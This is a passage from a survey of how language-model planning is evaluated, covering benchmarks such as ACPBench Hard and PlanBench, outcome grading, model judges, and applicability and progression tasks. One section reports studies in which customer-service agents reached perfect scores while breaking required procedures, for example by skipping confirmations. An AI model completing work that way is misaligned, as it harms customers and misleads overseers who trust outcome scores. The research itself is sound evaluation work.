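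The breakdown of failures is more informative than the averages. The following table, calculated from the paper's percentages, gives the outcomes of four combinations on the 40 solvable tasks:

| Model and method | Goal reached | All actions applicable, goal not reached | Inapplicable action or unreadable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, planning in advance, step-by-step reasoning | 31 | 1 | 8 |
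| GPT-4o-mini, planning in advance, step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 2 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, planning in advance, plain request | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| GPT-4o-mini, acting with a critic | 0 | 12 | 28 |

The second and third rows have almost the same success rate, but Flash-Lite wrote eight plans that obeyed every rule and missed the goal, whereas GPT-4o-mini wrote two. In the last row, the agent never attempted anything impossible in 12 of the 40 runs, even though the success rate would suggest total failure. Because each rejected proposal counted as a call, agents with a critic used up their permitted calls in 15% of runs on solvable tasks across the four models, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

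Across all the prompting methods, the most common failure by far was a plan with an inapplicable action, which accounted for 89% of failed plans. Plans that were executable but missed the goal made up 2.5% to 9% of the total, depending on the method, and about 1% of outputs were unreadable.

These failures would have different consequences in real use, even though they all count as zero in a success rate. One of the paper's examples has two servers, each handling one batch of traffic, and a third batch waiting. The goal is to move everything to the first server and switch off the second. An agent that assigns the waiting batch and then says it has finished has missed the goal but done no harm, while an agent that starts by switching off the second server has tried to cut off live traffic.

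In an even starker case from Wang and colleagues' older results, GPT-4, o1-mini and o1-preview all scored zero on ten problems in Floortile, where the painting robots can trap themselves behind wet tiles. GPT-4 and o1-mini each broke the rules in nine of the ten problems. o1-preview broke them in only three, and in the other seven it failed to find a way to the goal. The success rate does not reflect this improvement in following the rules.

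Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that developers put a validator between the agent and the world to block inapplicable actions before they happen. In their setting, this would turn the most common failure into an error message. They did not test whether the agents would then recover. The proportions above may not hold for newer models.

### Problems with no solution

A validator checks a plan by running it, but when a model answers that one of the ten unsolvable tasks has no plan, there is nothing to run. Grading that answer requires knowing beforehand that the task is unsolvable, which can require searching every reachable state. This is easy for small problems such as the ferry problem, where a program can go through all 16 states and confirm that none has both cars aboard, so a problem with that goal has no solution.

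Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made their unsolvable tasks by slightly changing solvable ones. For instance, they removed the only lorry in the destination city, or lowered a server's capacity below the traffic it had to handle. In the instructions, they told the models how to report that a task was impossible.

The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts (9%), and 13 of those 32 came from a single Gripper task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. The best combinations recognised four of the ten unsolvable tasks. The models made the opposite mistake, claiming that a solvable task had no plan, in only one of 1,440 attempts. They seem to have had a strong habit of attempting whatever they were asked to do. This habit is a problem for agents that act, because about nine in ten of the runs in which an agent failed to notice that the task was impossible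 ended with an inapplicable action.

A benchmark with only solvable problems would never detect a model's failure to recognise unsolvable ones, and might even reward it. GPT-4o scored 78% on the solvable tasks but 68% on the full set of 50, because it recognised only three of the ten unsolvable ones. Longer reasoning may not fix this. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* found that o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

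### Work without a formal model

Kokel and colleagues' objection is stronger outside formal domains. Nobody has written down the preconditions and effects of every step in planning a holiday, answering a customer or repairing a program, so graders often check only the result.

How well this works depends on how much of the goal a program can test. Programs can test software fairly well. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real programming problems, runs the project's own tests on each answer and accepts any repair that makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Calendar problems like those in Natural Plan would need only a short program that checks whether everyone is free at the proposed time. It is much harder to test whether an itinerary is pleasant or a reply to a customer is helpful.

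AI developers now advise testers to grade results where they can. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, says testers often want to check that an agent took particular steps in a particular order. Anthropic found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers hadn't thought of, and recommends grading "what the agent produced, not the path it took". Similarly, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), writing from Google in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, suggest strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution, and looser checks of the outcome for complex tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but correct route.

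The main gain is that a grader that checks only where the cars end up accepts all 91 valid ferry plans without needing a list of them. The 11 plans with seven or nine actions leave the ferry at l0 instead of l1, so a grader that compared the whole final state with that of the optimal plan would wrongly reject them. This mistake also happens in practice. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's author had foreseen.

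Small errors in a grader can add up to a misleading score. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults, including that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the team fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Anthropic therefore advises testers to read transcripts of the runs, since a run marked as failed may contain a valid solution.

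Outcome grading does not check whether a plan followed the rules that apply along the way. In a formal model, the preconditions enforce the rules, so a plan that breaks one cannot reach the goal. Office software enforces far fewer rules, and a database will usually record a refund whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity first. *GroundEval* (2026) calls answers "state-invalid correct" when they are right but rest on evidence that the agent should not have used, such as a document written after the date in question or one that the user had no permission to see.

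*Willful Disobedience* (2026) tried to measure how common this is. Its data came from τ²-bench, a simulation of customer-service work that scores an agent on the final state of a database and on what it finally tells the customer. Among 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score, 48 contained at least one violation of the required procedure. These violations vary in seriousness. One of the paper's main examples, which occurred in 128 of the model's 140 runs, is writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The protocol forbids this, but it need not affect the outcome. Other violations, such as skipping a confirmation or a required tool, could cause real harm, so the figure of 48 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those runs contained serious violations.

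The type of violation also varies with the model. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used the earlier version of the same benchmark to study what it calls corrupt success, in which an agent completes a task improperly. GPT-5's violations were spread widely across types, whereas 78% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's were failures to follow policy or to represent it faithfully. Two models with equal success rates might therefore need different safeguards. The paper also found faults in the benchmark itself, including contradictory reward signals.

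A tester can keep most of the gain and avoid much of the loss by requiring a few steps without fixing the whole sequence. Anthropic's example of a test for refunds checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation, and leaves the rest to the agent. In Mullen and Gunderman's example, an agent asked about the current weather must consult a live search. An agent that guessed correctly from memory would fail, as it should, because the same guess could be wrong the next day. The equivalent in a formal planning model would be to add facts such as "identity checked" and make them preconditions of the refund. Either way, someone has to decide in advance which steps matter, and will probably forget some.

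### Language models as judges

When no program can check the result, developers often ask another language model to grade it. That model can read free text and accept a good answer that nobody foresaw, but it also makes mistakes.

A judge's verdict depends first on what it is given to read. *trajectory-judge* (2026) compares two versions of a judge. One reads only the goal and the final answer, so it cannot identify the step where a run went wrong. It is instructed not to mark a run as faulty just because it cannot verify a step. The other reads every thought, tool call and observation, and is instructed to count a right answer reached in the wrong way as a failure.

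A judge that sees a whole run can still miss errors in it. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on runs in which human experts had marked 281 errors. A single judge with a general prompt found at most 55% of them, while a set of specialised judges, each looking at one aspect such as the quality of the plan or the choice of tools, found 95%. These figures don't account for false alarms, and the specialised judges agreed with human graders only 73% of the time on this public dataset. Jia and colleagues also cite evidence that fixed rules tend to underestimate agents' success while model judges tend to overestimate it.

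Agreement can be higher on simpler judgements. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers compared a model judge's verdicts on web-browsing tasks with their own. They agreed with 41 of 50 verdicts on individual steps and 43 of 50 on final results, and took this as a sign that the judge was effective. But 86% agreement is not very high for comparing models. Suppose a judge gets 14% of successes and 14% of failures wrong. A model that succeeds on 90% of tasks would then score about 79%, and one that succeeds on 50% would score 50%, so the measured gap would be about 29 points instead of 40.

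A judge may also grade the same answers differently each time. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade one set of answers from GPT-5.4 three times. Across seven kinds of task, the highest and lowest success rates differed by about 7 points on average, and by 12 points on meeting planning. Many published differences between models are smaller than that. The researchers add that a judge weaker than the model it grades may be unable to solve the task itself, which leaves it little basis for a verdict.

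Repeating the grading reveals this kind of noise but not a consistent bias. GPT-5.4's strangely low scores on PlanBench varied by no more than 10 points between gradings, so noise alone cannot explain them. The judge may have rejected valid plans in the same way each time, or the model may have planned badly. PlanBench's problems have formal models, so running GPT-5.4's plans through VAL would show which explanation is right.

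## How planning is split into atomic tasks

A validator could show whether GPT-5.4's PlanBench plans were valid, but not why the model wrote the invalid ones. Kokel and colleagues begin *ACPBench Hard* with this problem. They argue that when a language model fails an end-to-end test, nobody can pinpoint the cause, because the model is a black box. This is a third argument for testing skills separately, and it applies even when a formal model makes plans easy to grade.

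Take the ferry plan that leaves out debarking c1 and so fails at its third action, boarding c0. Two different mistakes could lead to this plan. One model doesn't know that boarding requires an empty ferry. Another knows the rule but thinks that c1 got off at l1. Two short questions tell them apart:

- Which actions are possible when the ferry is at l0 with c1 aboard? The model that doesn't know the rule will include boarding c0.
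- What changes when the ferry sails from l0 to l1 with c1 aboard? The model that lost track of the car will say that c1 is now at l1.

A clearer statement of the rules might help one model, while an up-to-date description of the state after each action might help the other.

The argument is weaker in formal domains, where the validator already identifies the failing step and the missing fact. It also depends on the assumption that a model reasons the same way when it plans as when it answers a short question. A model might correctly answer that the ferry must be empty, but fail to apply this 40 steps into a plan.

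### The steps of a classical planner

Kokel and colleagues derived their tasks from what classical planners do, and the ferry problem shows most of the steps.

Before it searches, a planner drops actions that can never become applicable, such as sailing from a place to itself, and facts that can never become true.

At the starting state, the planner can sail the ferry to l1, which leaves five actions to the goal, or debark c1 at l0, which leaves seven. It isn't given these distances, so it needs a heuristic to choose between the two actions. Some heuristics use *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every valid plan. Here, the ferry must at some point be at l1, at some point be empty, and at some point have c0 aboard. The two goal facts bring the total to five landmarks, none of them true at the start. Each of the two actions achieves one landmark, so a plain count of those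 remaining gives four either way and doesn't show that sailing is better. LAMA, one of the planners that Corrêa and colleagues ran, uses a more refined count.

Once the planner has produced a plan, a validator can check it, and another program can remove unnecessary actions. Planners that don't guarantee optimal plans often include such actions.

The table sets out the eight tasks of ACPBench Hard. Seven come from the original ACPBench, and the next-action task is new.

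| Task | Step in planning | Question | Cost of computing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | List the possible actions | Which actions are applicable now? | Low: one pass through the actions |
| Progression | Work out the next state | Which facts does this action make true, and which false? | Low: one pass through the action's effects |
| Reachability | Drop impossible facts | Which fact can never become true from here? | PSPACE-hard |
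| Action reachability | Drop impossible actions | Which action can never become applicable from here? | PSPACE-hard |
| Landmarks | Guide the search | Which fact must be true at some point in every valid plan? | PSPACE-hard |
| Next action | Choose a direction | Which action shortens the distance to the goal? | PSPACE-hard |
| Validation | Check the plan | Which action in this sequence is the first inapplicable one? | Low: one pass through the sequence |
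| Justification | Prune the plan | Which action, or pair of consecutive actions, can the plan do without? | Low for one or two actions; NP-hard for pruning in general |

NP-hard problems, like PSPACE-hard ones, have no known method that is fast in every case.

Kokel and colleagues say that planners answer exactly these questions. This is true of applicability and progression, which any forward search computes at every state it expands, but only roughly true of reachability and landmarks. Exact answers to those can take as much computation as solving the problem, so planners use fast methods that find some of the unreachable facts and some of the landmarks. A model that always answered reachability and landmark questions correctly would outperform the planners' own methods.

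### What "atomic" should mean

Kokel and colleagues call the tasks "atomic" and describe them as critical for reliable planning. If the purpose is diagnosis, an atomic task should test a skill that planning uses, and a tester should be able to ask it separately and check the answer with a program. A wrong answer should also narrow down why a plan failed.

A task can meet these conditions and still be hard. A small addition to the ferry problem shows why half the tasks are, in the worst case, as hard as planning itself. Suppose we add an action, "declare the job done", whose preconditions are that both cars are at l1 and whose only effect is a new fact, "job done". Determining whether "job done" can ever become true, or whether the new action can ever become applicable, also determines whether the problem has a valid plan.

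For landmarks, suppose instead that a helicopter can put both cars at l1 once somebody has called it. "Helicopter called" is a landmark exactly when the ferry alone cannot get both cars there. Someone who could always name an action that shortens the distance to the goal could produce an optimal plan by naming six such actions in turn. These constructions work for any planning problem, including ones far too large to search.

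The tasks can be tested separately, but they are not independent. One sample question in *ACPBench Hard* gives a sequence of 12 ferry actions and asks for the first inapplicable one. The answer is the fifth, which boards a car that is already aboard. To find it, a model must check preconditions five times and update the state four times. An error at any step, including a miscount, produces a wrong answer. Action reachability also depends on reachability, because all of an action's preconditions must be able to hold in the same state.

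Because the tasks overlap, comparing their scores can help a tester. If a model does well on applicability and progression but badly on validation, it probably has trouble keeping track over many steps. A low validation score alone would not show this. Even applicability is not a minimal question when the model has to list every applicable action. A sample problem with 20 cars has 82 concrete actions, excluding trips from a place to itself, and only two are applicable.

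One drawback of the split is that some answers are hard to check. A program can check an answer on applicability, progression or validation by comparing it with a stored one, and it can check a pruned plan by running it. Checking answers to the other four tasks may require a planner. If a model answers that some fact can never become true, the checker sets that fact as a goal and looks for a plan, and the answer is right only if no plan exists. Kokel and colleagues pointed out the difficulty of grading plans, but their own benchmark has a worse form of the same problem, because several answers may be right and confirming one can be as hard as planning. They deal with this by storing lists of known right and wrong answers and running a planner only for answers on neither list.

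The skills that planning uses depend on the planner's method. The four-line ferry rule involves no landmarks or distances, and neither does putting every block on the table before building the stacks, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did. A model that plans this way could fail the landmarks task and still solve the problem. Progression and applicability are harder to do without, at least for a model that must write a whole plan under unfamiliar rules and without feedback.

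To explain why agents fail, Kokel and colleagues pair each task with a mistake that researchers have seen agents make. A model weak at applicability would call tools that don't exist, one weak at progression would treat a deleted item as if it were still there, and one weak at reachability would attempt impossible goals. The pairings are plausible, but they rest on reports about other systems. A stronger test would give the same model whole problems and atomic questions about the states where its plans failed.

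### From PDDL files to 1,040 questions

The questions come from 13 domains. Eleven are classics of planning research, such as Ferry, Blocksworld and Logistics. Another, Alfworld, covers household chores such as putting a pan on a table. Kokel and colleagues wrote the last one, Swap, in which people trade items or roles. Swap has one kind of action, while Alfworld has 19.

For the original ACPBench, Kokel and colleagues built the questions as follows:

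1. They took 25 problem files of varying size for each domain.
2. They ran classical planners to collect 1,000 plans for each problem.
3. They gathered the states that these plans pass through, and took random actions from those states to reach more varied ones.
4. They computed a question and its answer from the PDDL.
5. They put the question into English with their hand-written templates for the domain, the problem and the actions.

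ACPBench Hard follows much the same procedure, with ten questions for each combination of its eight tasks and 13 domains, or 1,040 in total. All of them are open-ended, so the model has to produce the answer itself.

Kokel and colleagues can call the answers provably correct because of step 4. For applicability and progression, a program applies the definitions. For validation, they take a valid plan and replace one action with an inapplicable one. Every action before it comes from the valid plan, so the replacement must be the first action that fails.

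It is harder to determine whether a fact can ever become true. One sequence of actions that makes the fact true proves that it can. To prove that it cannot, a program solves a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false. Facts then only accumulate, so the calculation is quick, and any fact that cannot become true in the simplified problem cannot become true in the real one. Other methods find pairs of facts that can each be true but never at the same time, such as "the ferry is empty" and "c1 is aboard".

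A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan, so a single valid plan that avoids a fact proves that it is not a landmark. A planning algorithm identifies some facts that are certainly landmarks.

These methods don't resolve every case. For reachability and action reachability, Kokel and colleagues leave out any state where they have neither found an unreachable item nor established that everything is reachable. This helps keep the answer key correct but probably biases the questions towards cases that can be decided with simple arguments.

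The proofs also cover only the formal answer, not the English wording of the question. The test is fairly small, with 130 open questions per task, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. In the score for one task in one domain, each question is worth ten points.

### Other ways to divide the work

Weinan He and colleagues had already split planning up in TRAC (2023), which has four tasks: predicting the result of a sequence of actions, judging whether the sequence is executable, planning, and recognising a goal. According to *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024), TRAC covers one domain, with at most five objects and sequences of up to three actions, and all its answers are true or false. TRAC can show that a model predicts results better than it judges executability, but because its only domain is stacking blocks, it can't show whether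 the weakness is specific to that domain.

PlanBench has eight test cases. Valmeekam and colleagues class two as planning proper (finding a valid plan and finding an optimal one) and the other six as simpler auxiliary tasks. But four of those six still require a whole plan. The model must replan after an unexpected change, extend a pattern, reuse part of an earlier plan, or plan for a goal stated in a different way. When a model fails one of these, the cause is as hard to identify as in any end-to-end test. Only predicting the result of a sequence of actions and verifying a plan are smaller tasks.

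PlanBench's verification case is more informative than the one in ACPBench Hard. A model that rejects a plan must name the first action that fails and a missing precondition, or else a goal fact that the plan never achieves, whereas ACPBench Hard requires only the position of the failing action. The results also cast doubt on whether the atomic tasks are simpler than planning. GPT-4 correctly predicted the result of an action sequence in 191 of 600 Blocksworld cases and found a valid plan in 206. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 planned without knowing what its actions did, because listing every fact in a final state leaves more room for small slips than writing a short plan.

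Handa and colleagues test reasoning about actions without goals. They regard this reasoning as a prerequisite for planning and much easier to compute than planning itself. Their six question categories cover the facts about one object, the full state, which actions are possible, the effects of an action, counting, and combinations of these. The test set has 3,498 questions from eight domains, each posed after a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions.

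Kokel and colleagues object that such sequences make errors harder to locate, because a wrong answer about which actions are possible may come from losing track of the state several steps earlier. The objection is fair for any single question, but comparing results across sequence lengths answers much of it. On the open questions, GPT-4o averaged 60% after one action and 57% after 10 and after 19. After a single action, it already scored 88% on facts about one object but only 27% on which actions are possible, so long sequences explain little of that gap.

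In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) propose answering questions of this type by having a language model extract the actions and the question from the text, carry out the actions one at a time, and read the answer off the final state. If this works, several of the six categories test the same skill, progression, and differ in how the answer is read from the final state.

ActionReasoningBench also tests indirect effects, which ACPBench leaves out. In ACPBench each action lists everything it changes. Handa and colleagues added facts that follow from other facts, such as a block being "stable" whenever it is on the table with nothing on top of it. GPT-4o got none of the open questions about such facts right, and o1-preview got about 18%, which works out at 7 of 38. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, although people graded the answers. The language model Llama-3.1-70B graded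 the other open answers, so the 27% and 88% above are less certain than scores from a formal checker would be.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem differently, separating planning from execution. Its 4,209 cases involve realistic tools, and some include images or video. In most of them, the model writes a complete plan or chooses its next few steps, and a language model judges the result without anyone carrying it out. A low score suggests poor planning, but if an agent scores well and still fails in practice, the problem is more likely execution. The other benchmarks can't make this distinction because they don't involve acting.

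Within planning, though, the benchmark is coarser than ACPBench. The judge assigns errors to six types, including misunderstood goals, broken constraints, misused tools and invented facts. A single type, "logic error", covers missing prerequisites, wrong ordering and circular reasoning, so it would include both ferry mistakes from the start of this section. Sun and colleagues say that their benchmark is not a formal planning benchmark.

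It does include a practical counterpart of the reachability tasks, where the model should refuse because it lacks a necessary tool. GPT-5 refused in 75% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16%. These figures are hard to compare with the 9% that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found, because they tested older models on formal tasks.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether better plans lead to better results. On 200 tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation, three models each wrote a plan, revised it after a critique based on the six error types, and carried it out. GPT-4o's share of plans judged correct rose from 35% to 65.5%, but its average reward rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. The other two models showed the same pattern. Some of the increase in plan scores is expected because the critique used the benchmark's own categories. The small gain in reward could mean that most of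 the remaining failures happen in execution, or that the judge approves plans that would not work. Checking the revised plans against a formal model of the customer-service rules would help distinguish these explanations.

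## Which actions are possible, and what they change

Applicability and progression, the first two tasks in ACPBench Hard, involve only the current state and a single step from it.

### Listing the possible actions

If *A* is the set of all actions and pre(*a*) the preconditions of action *a*, the applicable actions in a state *s* are:

A(s) = {a ∈ A : pre(a) ⊆ s}

A program finds this set by going through the actions one at a time and looking up each precondition. In the starting state of the ferry problem, the ferry is at l0 with c1 aboard and c0 is also at l0, which gives the following result:

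| Action | Missing preconditions | Applicable? |
|---|---|---|
| Sail from l0 to l1 | none | yes |
| Sail from l1 to l0 | ferry at l1 | no |
| Board c0 at l0 | ferry empty | no |
| Board c0 at l1 | c0 at l1; ferry at l1; ferry empty | no |
| Board c1 at l0 | c1 at l0; ferry empty | no |
| Board c1 at l1 | c1 at l1; ferry at l1; ferry empty | no |
| Debark c0 at l0 | c0 aboard | no |
| Debark c0 at l1 | c0 aboard; ferry at l1 | no |
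| Debark c1 at l0 | none | yes |
| Debark c1 at l1 | ferry at l1 | no |

The whole check takes at most 22 look-ups, and the version with 20 cars takes 202. In the worst case, the number of look-ups grows with the number of actions times the number of facts, but it is usually smaller because actions usually have only a few preconditions.

For the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions in the original ACPBench, Kokel and colleagues drew right answers at random from the applicable actions and wrong ones at random from the rest. As a result, some wrong options are much easier to reject than others. The car c0 and the ferry are both at l0, so boarding c0 there fails only because c1 is already on the ferry. Boarding c0 at l1 fails all three preconditions. Half of the eight impossible ferry actions fail only one precondition, and a test that used only those as wrong options would be harder.

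In ACPBench Hard, the model has to list every applicable action. Kokel and colleagues give a score of 1 if the list matches the correct set exactly and 0 otherwise, so "sail to l1" alone scores 0 in the ferry example. They kept only states with at most 100 applicable actions. In 11 of the 13 domains, no state had more than ten, but the average was 38 in Swap and 66 in Alfworld.

### Working out what changes

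Progression uses the transition rule, s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). For the open questions, the model must list the facts that become true and, separately, the facts that become false. Sailing from l0 to l1 makes "ferry at l1" true and "ferry at l0" false. Debarking c1 at l0 makes "c1 at l0" and "ferry empty" true and "c1 aboard" false.

A program can compute the answer from the action's effects alone. Every ferry action changes two or three facts, whether there are two cars or 20.

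The scoring is again all or nothing, which is easy to justify here. If a model forgets that "ferry at l0" becomes false, the next state has the ferry in two places at once, and every later step starts from that error.

The yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions also cover facts that do not change. Kokel and colleagues sort all the facts of a problem into four groups according to whether they were true before the action and whether they are true after it. For sailing from l0 to l1, the groups are:

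| Before | After | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | c1 aboard; c0 at l0 |
| True | False | ferry at l0 |
| False | True | ferry at l1 |
| False | False | ferry empty; c0 aboard; c0 at l1; c1 at l0; c1 at l1 |

They draw yes-or-no questions from every group, and each multiple-choice question has one option from each group that isn't empty.

Seven of the nine facts stay the same, and some of them are easy to get wrong. The car c1 has travelled to l1, but "c1 at l1" remains false because in this domain a car is at a place only once it is ashore. If all the questions were about facts that change, a model could do well by assuming that everything mentioned in a question has changed. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave the name *frame problem* to the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. The formal model avoids this problem by treating any fact not listed in an action's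 effects as unchanged, but a language model reading prose has to apply that rule itself.

The open questions test unchanged facts only indirectly. The model never has to write them down, but it loses the point if it lists one as a change.

### Scores on the open questions

The table gives scores from Kokel and colleagues for models released up to August 2025, and from Huang and colleagues for the two 2026 models. The rows for 2024 and early 2025 are now mainly of historical interest.

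| Model | Released | Applicability | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 14% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 25% | 78% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 44% | 89% |
| DeepSeek R1 | early 2025 | 5% | 77% |
| GPT OSS 120B | August 2025 | 0% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2026 | 35.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 39.2% | 76.2% |

None of the four small and medium-sized models that Kokel and colleagues tested scored above 2% on applicability, although they scored 36% to 43% on progression.

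Some of the low applicability scores probably reflect the test conditions. Kokel and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens, which a reasoning model such as DeepSeek R1 can use up before answering. In Alfworld, that limit allows about 15 tokens per action for a list of average length, even if the model spends none on reasoning. They raised the limit to 4,000 for GPT OSS 120B, which still got no applicability question right. The same model scored 79% on progression, which suggests a problem with the length or format of its applicability answers. Huang and colleagues allowed far longer answers, so the scores for 2026 aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

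List length also explains much of the gap between the two tasks. o1-preview scored 90% or 100% in Blocksworld, Grid, Goldminer and Visitall, where lists average fewer than five actions. In the other nine domains it averaged 21% and never exceeded 50%.

In 2024, GPT-4o correctly judged whether a single action was possible about 97% of the time on ACPBench's yes-or-no questions. By a rough calculation, if its mistakes were independent, it would judge all ten actions of the small ferry problem correctly 74% of the time, but all 82 actions of the 20-car version only 8% of the time. A model could therefore score low on the open questions even with a fairly good grasp of preconditions.

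Huang and colleagues also let the models analyse their failures and try again. Qwen3.5-27B then reached 46.9% on applicability and 82.3% on progression, and Gemma-4-12B reached 46.2% and 84.6%. These gains are close to the margin of error with 130 questions per task, and both models had more than one attempt. The researchers did not test the strongest commercial models, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

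The closest evidence for stronger models comes from *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026). A Petri net is a diagram of places that hold counters and transitions that move the counters. A transition can fire only if its input places hold enough counters, and firing removes counters from some places and adds them to others. These two rules correspond closely to applicability and progression. In the ferry problem, each fact would be a place, and sailing to l1 would move a counter from "ferry at l0" to "ferry at l1".

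In one of the benchmark's four categories, the model must count the different states reachable within a given number of steps. In the ferry example, three states are reachable within one step, including the starting state, and six within two. A model that overlooked boarding c0 after debarking c1 would count five, so a correct answer depends on finding every possible action.

Koussios and colleagues report only averages over the four categories, but a high average implies a minimum score in each one. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 96.4% on the easy level at its highest reasoning setting, so it must have answered at least 85% of the easy counting questions correctly. Claude Opus 5 averaged 92.7%, so it must have answered at least 70% correctly. At least on small problems, the strongest models of 2026 can apparently list possible actions much more reliably than the ACPBench Hard scores suggest. On the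 hard level the two models averaged 77.8% and 71.7%, which is too low to support a similar conclusion.

### Typical mistakes

*What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo and six open models an initial state and a sequence of actions, and asked them to describe the final state. In a separate test, the models had to pick the one applicable action out of four. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, scored 69% on describing the state and 71% on picking the action.

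These averages hide large differences between domains. In Depots, where hoists and lorries move crates, GPT-4 Turbo picked the applicable action in 84% of cases but described the state correctly in only 16%. In Minigrid, a maze with locked doors, it picked the applicable action in 38% of cases and described the state correctly in 86%. A single score combining the two tasks would not have shown that the model was weak at a different task in each domain.

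Hirsch and colleagues examined 30 of the models' mistakes and found two common types. Models put an object in two places or conditions at once, such as a ball that was both in the robot's grip and on the floor of a room. They also ignored actions, treating a door as still locked after the robot had unlocked it, or a car as still on the shore after it had boarded the ferry. The models had left out the step of the transition rule that removes the facts an action makes false.

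Kokel and colleagues found a different pattern of mistakes in o1-preview's progression answers. The model missed facts that become true more often than facts that become false, perhaps because the question explicitly asks for a list of the latter. For example, it didn't list a block as becoming "clear" after the hand stacks it on another block. It also made up effects. In Rovers, where vehicles explore a planet, it wrote that sending rock data to the lander empties the rover's sample store.

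The "clear" example may reflect a gap in the prose description more than a failure of reasoning. Most people would say that the top block had nothing on it all along, but in the formal model a block in the hand does not count as clear. The ferry prompt is also incomplete, because it describes boarding as loading a car at a location without stating that the ferry must be there too.

The results for DeepSeek V3 support the explanation that unclear wording causes errors on progression. When Kokel and colleagues gave it the PDDL files instead of prose, its progression score rose from 76% to 87%, so its errors fell by nearly half. Its applicability score rose only from 21% to 31%, so unclear wording explains much less of its difficulty with that task.

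Some applicability mistakes are cruder. In four answers, Llama 3.1 8B invented objects that didn't fit the naming pattern in the question, and in five it repeated the same actions until it ran out of space. Huang and colleagues found that incomplete lists were a common fault when Qwen3.5-27B kept notes in files while it worked. Models can also repeat an action after being told it is invalid. GPT-4 Turbo did this in more than 30% of its failed plans in a travel-planning study by Xie and colleagues, which Kokel and colleagues cite.

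### Does a plan need the whole list?

A model that writes a plan needs to find only one useful applicable action at each step. The six-action ferry plan never debarks c1 at l0, so a model that overlooks that action can still solve the problem optimally. This is the main objection to the applicability task, and there is good evidence for it.

In Kokel and colleagues' tests, o1-preview scored 80% and GPT-4o 55% on the next-action task, where the model must name an action that shortens the distance to the goal. They scored 44% and 25% on listing all the applicable actions. Every correct next action is applicable, so both models could often find a possible and useful action in domains where they could not list all the possible ones.

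*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* provides a more direct test. The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on optimal plans for Blocksworld and a simplified Logistics domain, after which it solved 99% to 100% of new problems of the same size. They stopped it at a random step of each plan and compared the probabilities it gave to every possible next action. It ranked all the applicable actions above all the inapplicable ones in only 9% of Blocksworld cases and 4% of Logistics cases.

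After training on random sequences of possible actions instead, the model passed this ranking test in about 80% of cases. But it reached none of the goals in Blocksworld problems with six to ten blocks, which is more blocks than it had seen in training. The model trained on optimal plans reached 59% of the goals with six blocks and 6% with ten. Better knowledge of which actions are possible did not lead to better planning here, though the random sequences were very short, which may have hurt the model on larger problems.

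The ranking test may also understate what the models had learned. A model trained only on optimal plans learns to give a low probability to actions that are possible but not useful. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated possible from impossible actions almost perfectly.

The reply to the objection is that a program that searches for plans needs more from the list than a model that writes one directly. A list of actions is *sound* if every action on it is applicable, and *complete* if it leaves out no applicable action. Suppose a search program asks a language model for the possible actions in the starting state, gets correct lists everywhere else, and looks for the shortest plan:

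| Model's list | Sound? | Complete? | Shortest plan the program finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail to l1; debark c1 | yes | yes | the valid six-action plan |
| Sail to l1 | yes | no | the same plan |
| Debark c1 | yes | no | a valid eight-action plan |
| Sail to l1; debark c1; board c0 | no | yes | an impossible four-action plan |

The impossible plan is to board c0 while c1 is still aboard, sail, and debark both cars. If the program applies the effects of boarding without checking the preconditions, every later action looks valid. The plan is also shorter than any valid one, so a program searching for the best plan chooses it, and one action wrongly listed as possible can end up in the final answer.

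An incomplete list does less harm when a problem has many valid plans, because the program can often find another one. It does the most harm when every plan needs the missing action. If the model never listed sailing, the program would find no plan and might report that none exists. Trusting a plan therefore requires soundness, while trusting a report that no plan exists requires completeness.

Kokel and colleagues consider made-up actions arguably worse than missing ones, and they also calculated scores that give partial credit to answers with no made-up actions. The credit is the share of the applicable actions the answer includes, so "sail to l1" alone would score 0.5. With partial credit, o1-preview's score rises from 44% to 57% and Mixtral 8x22B's from 10% to 38%.

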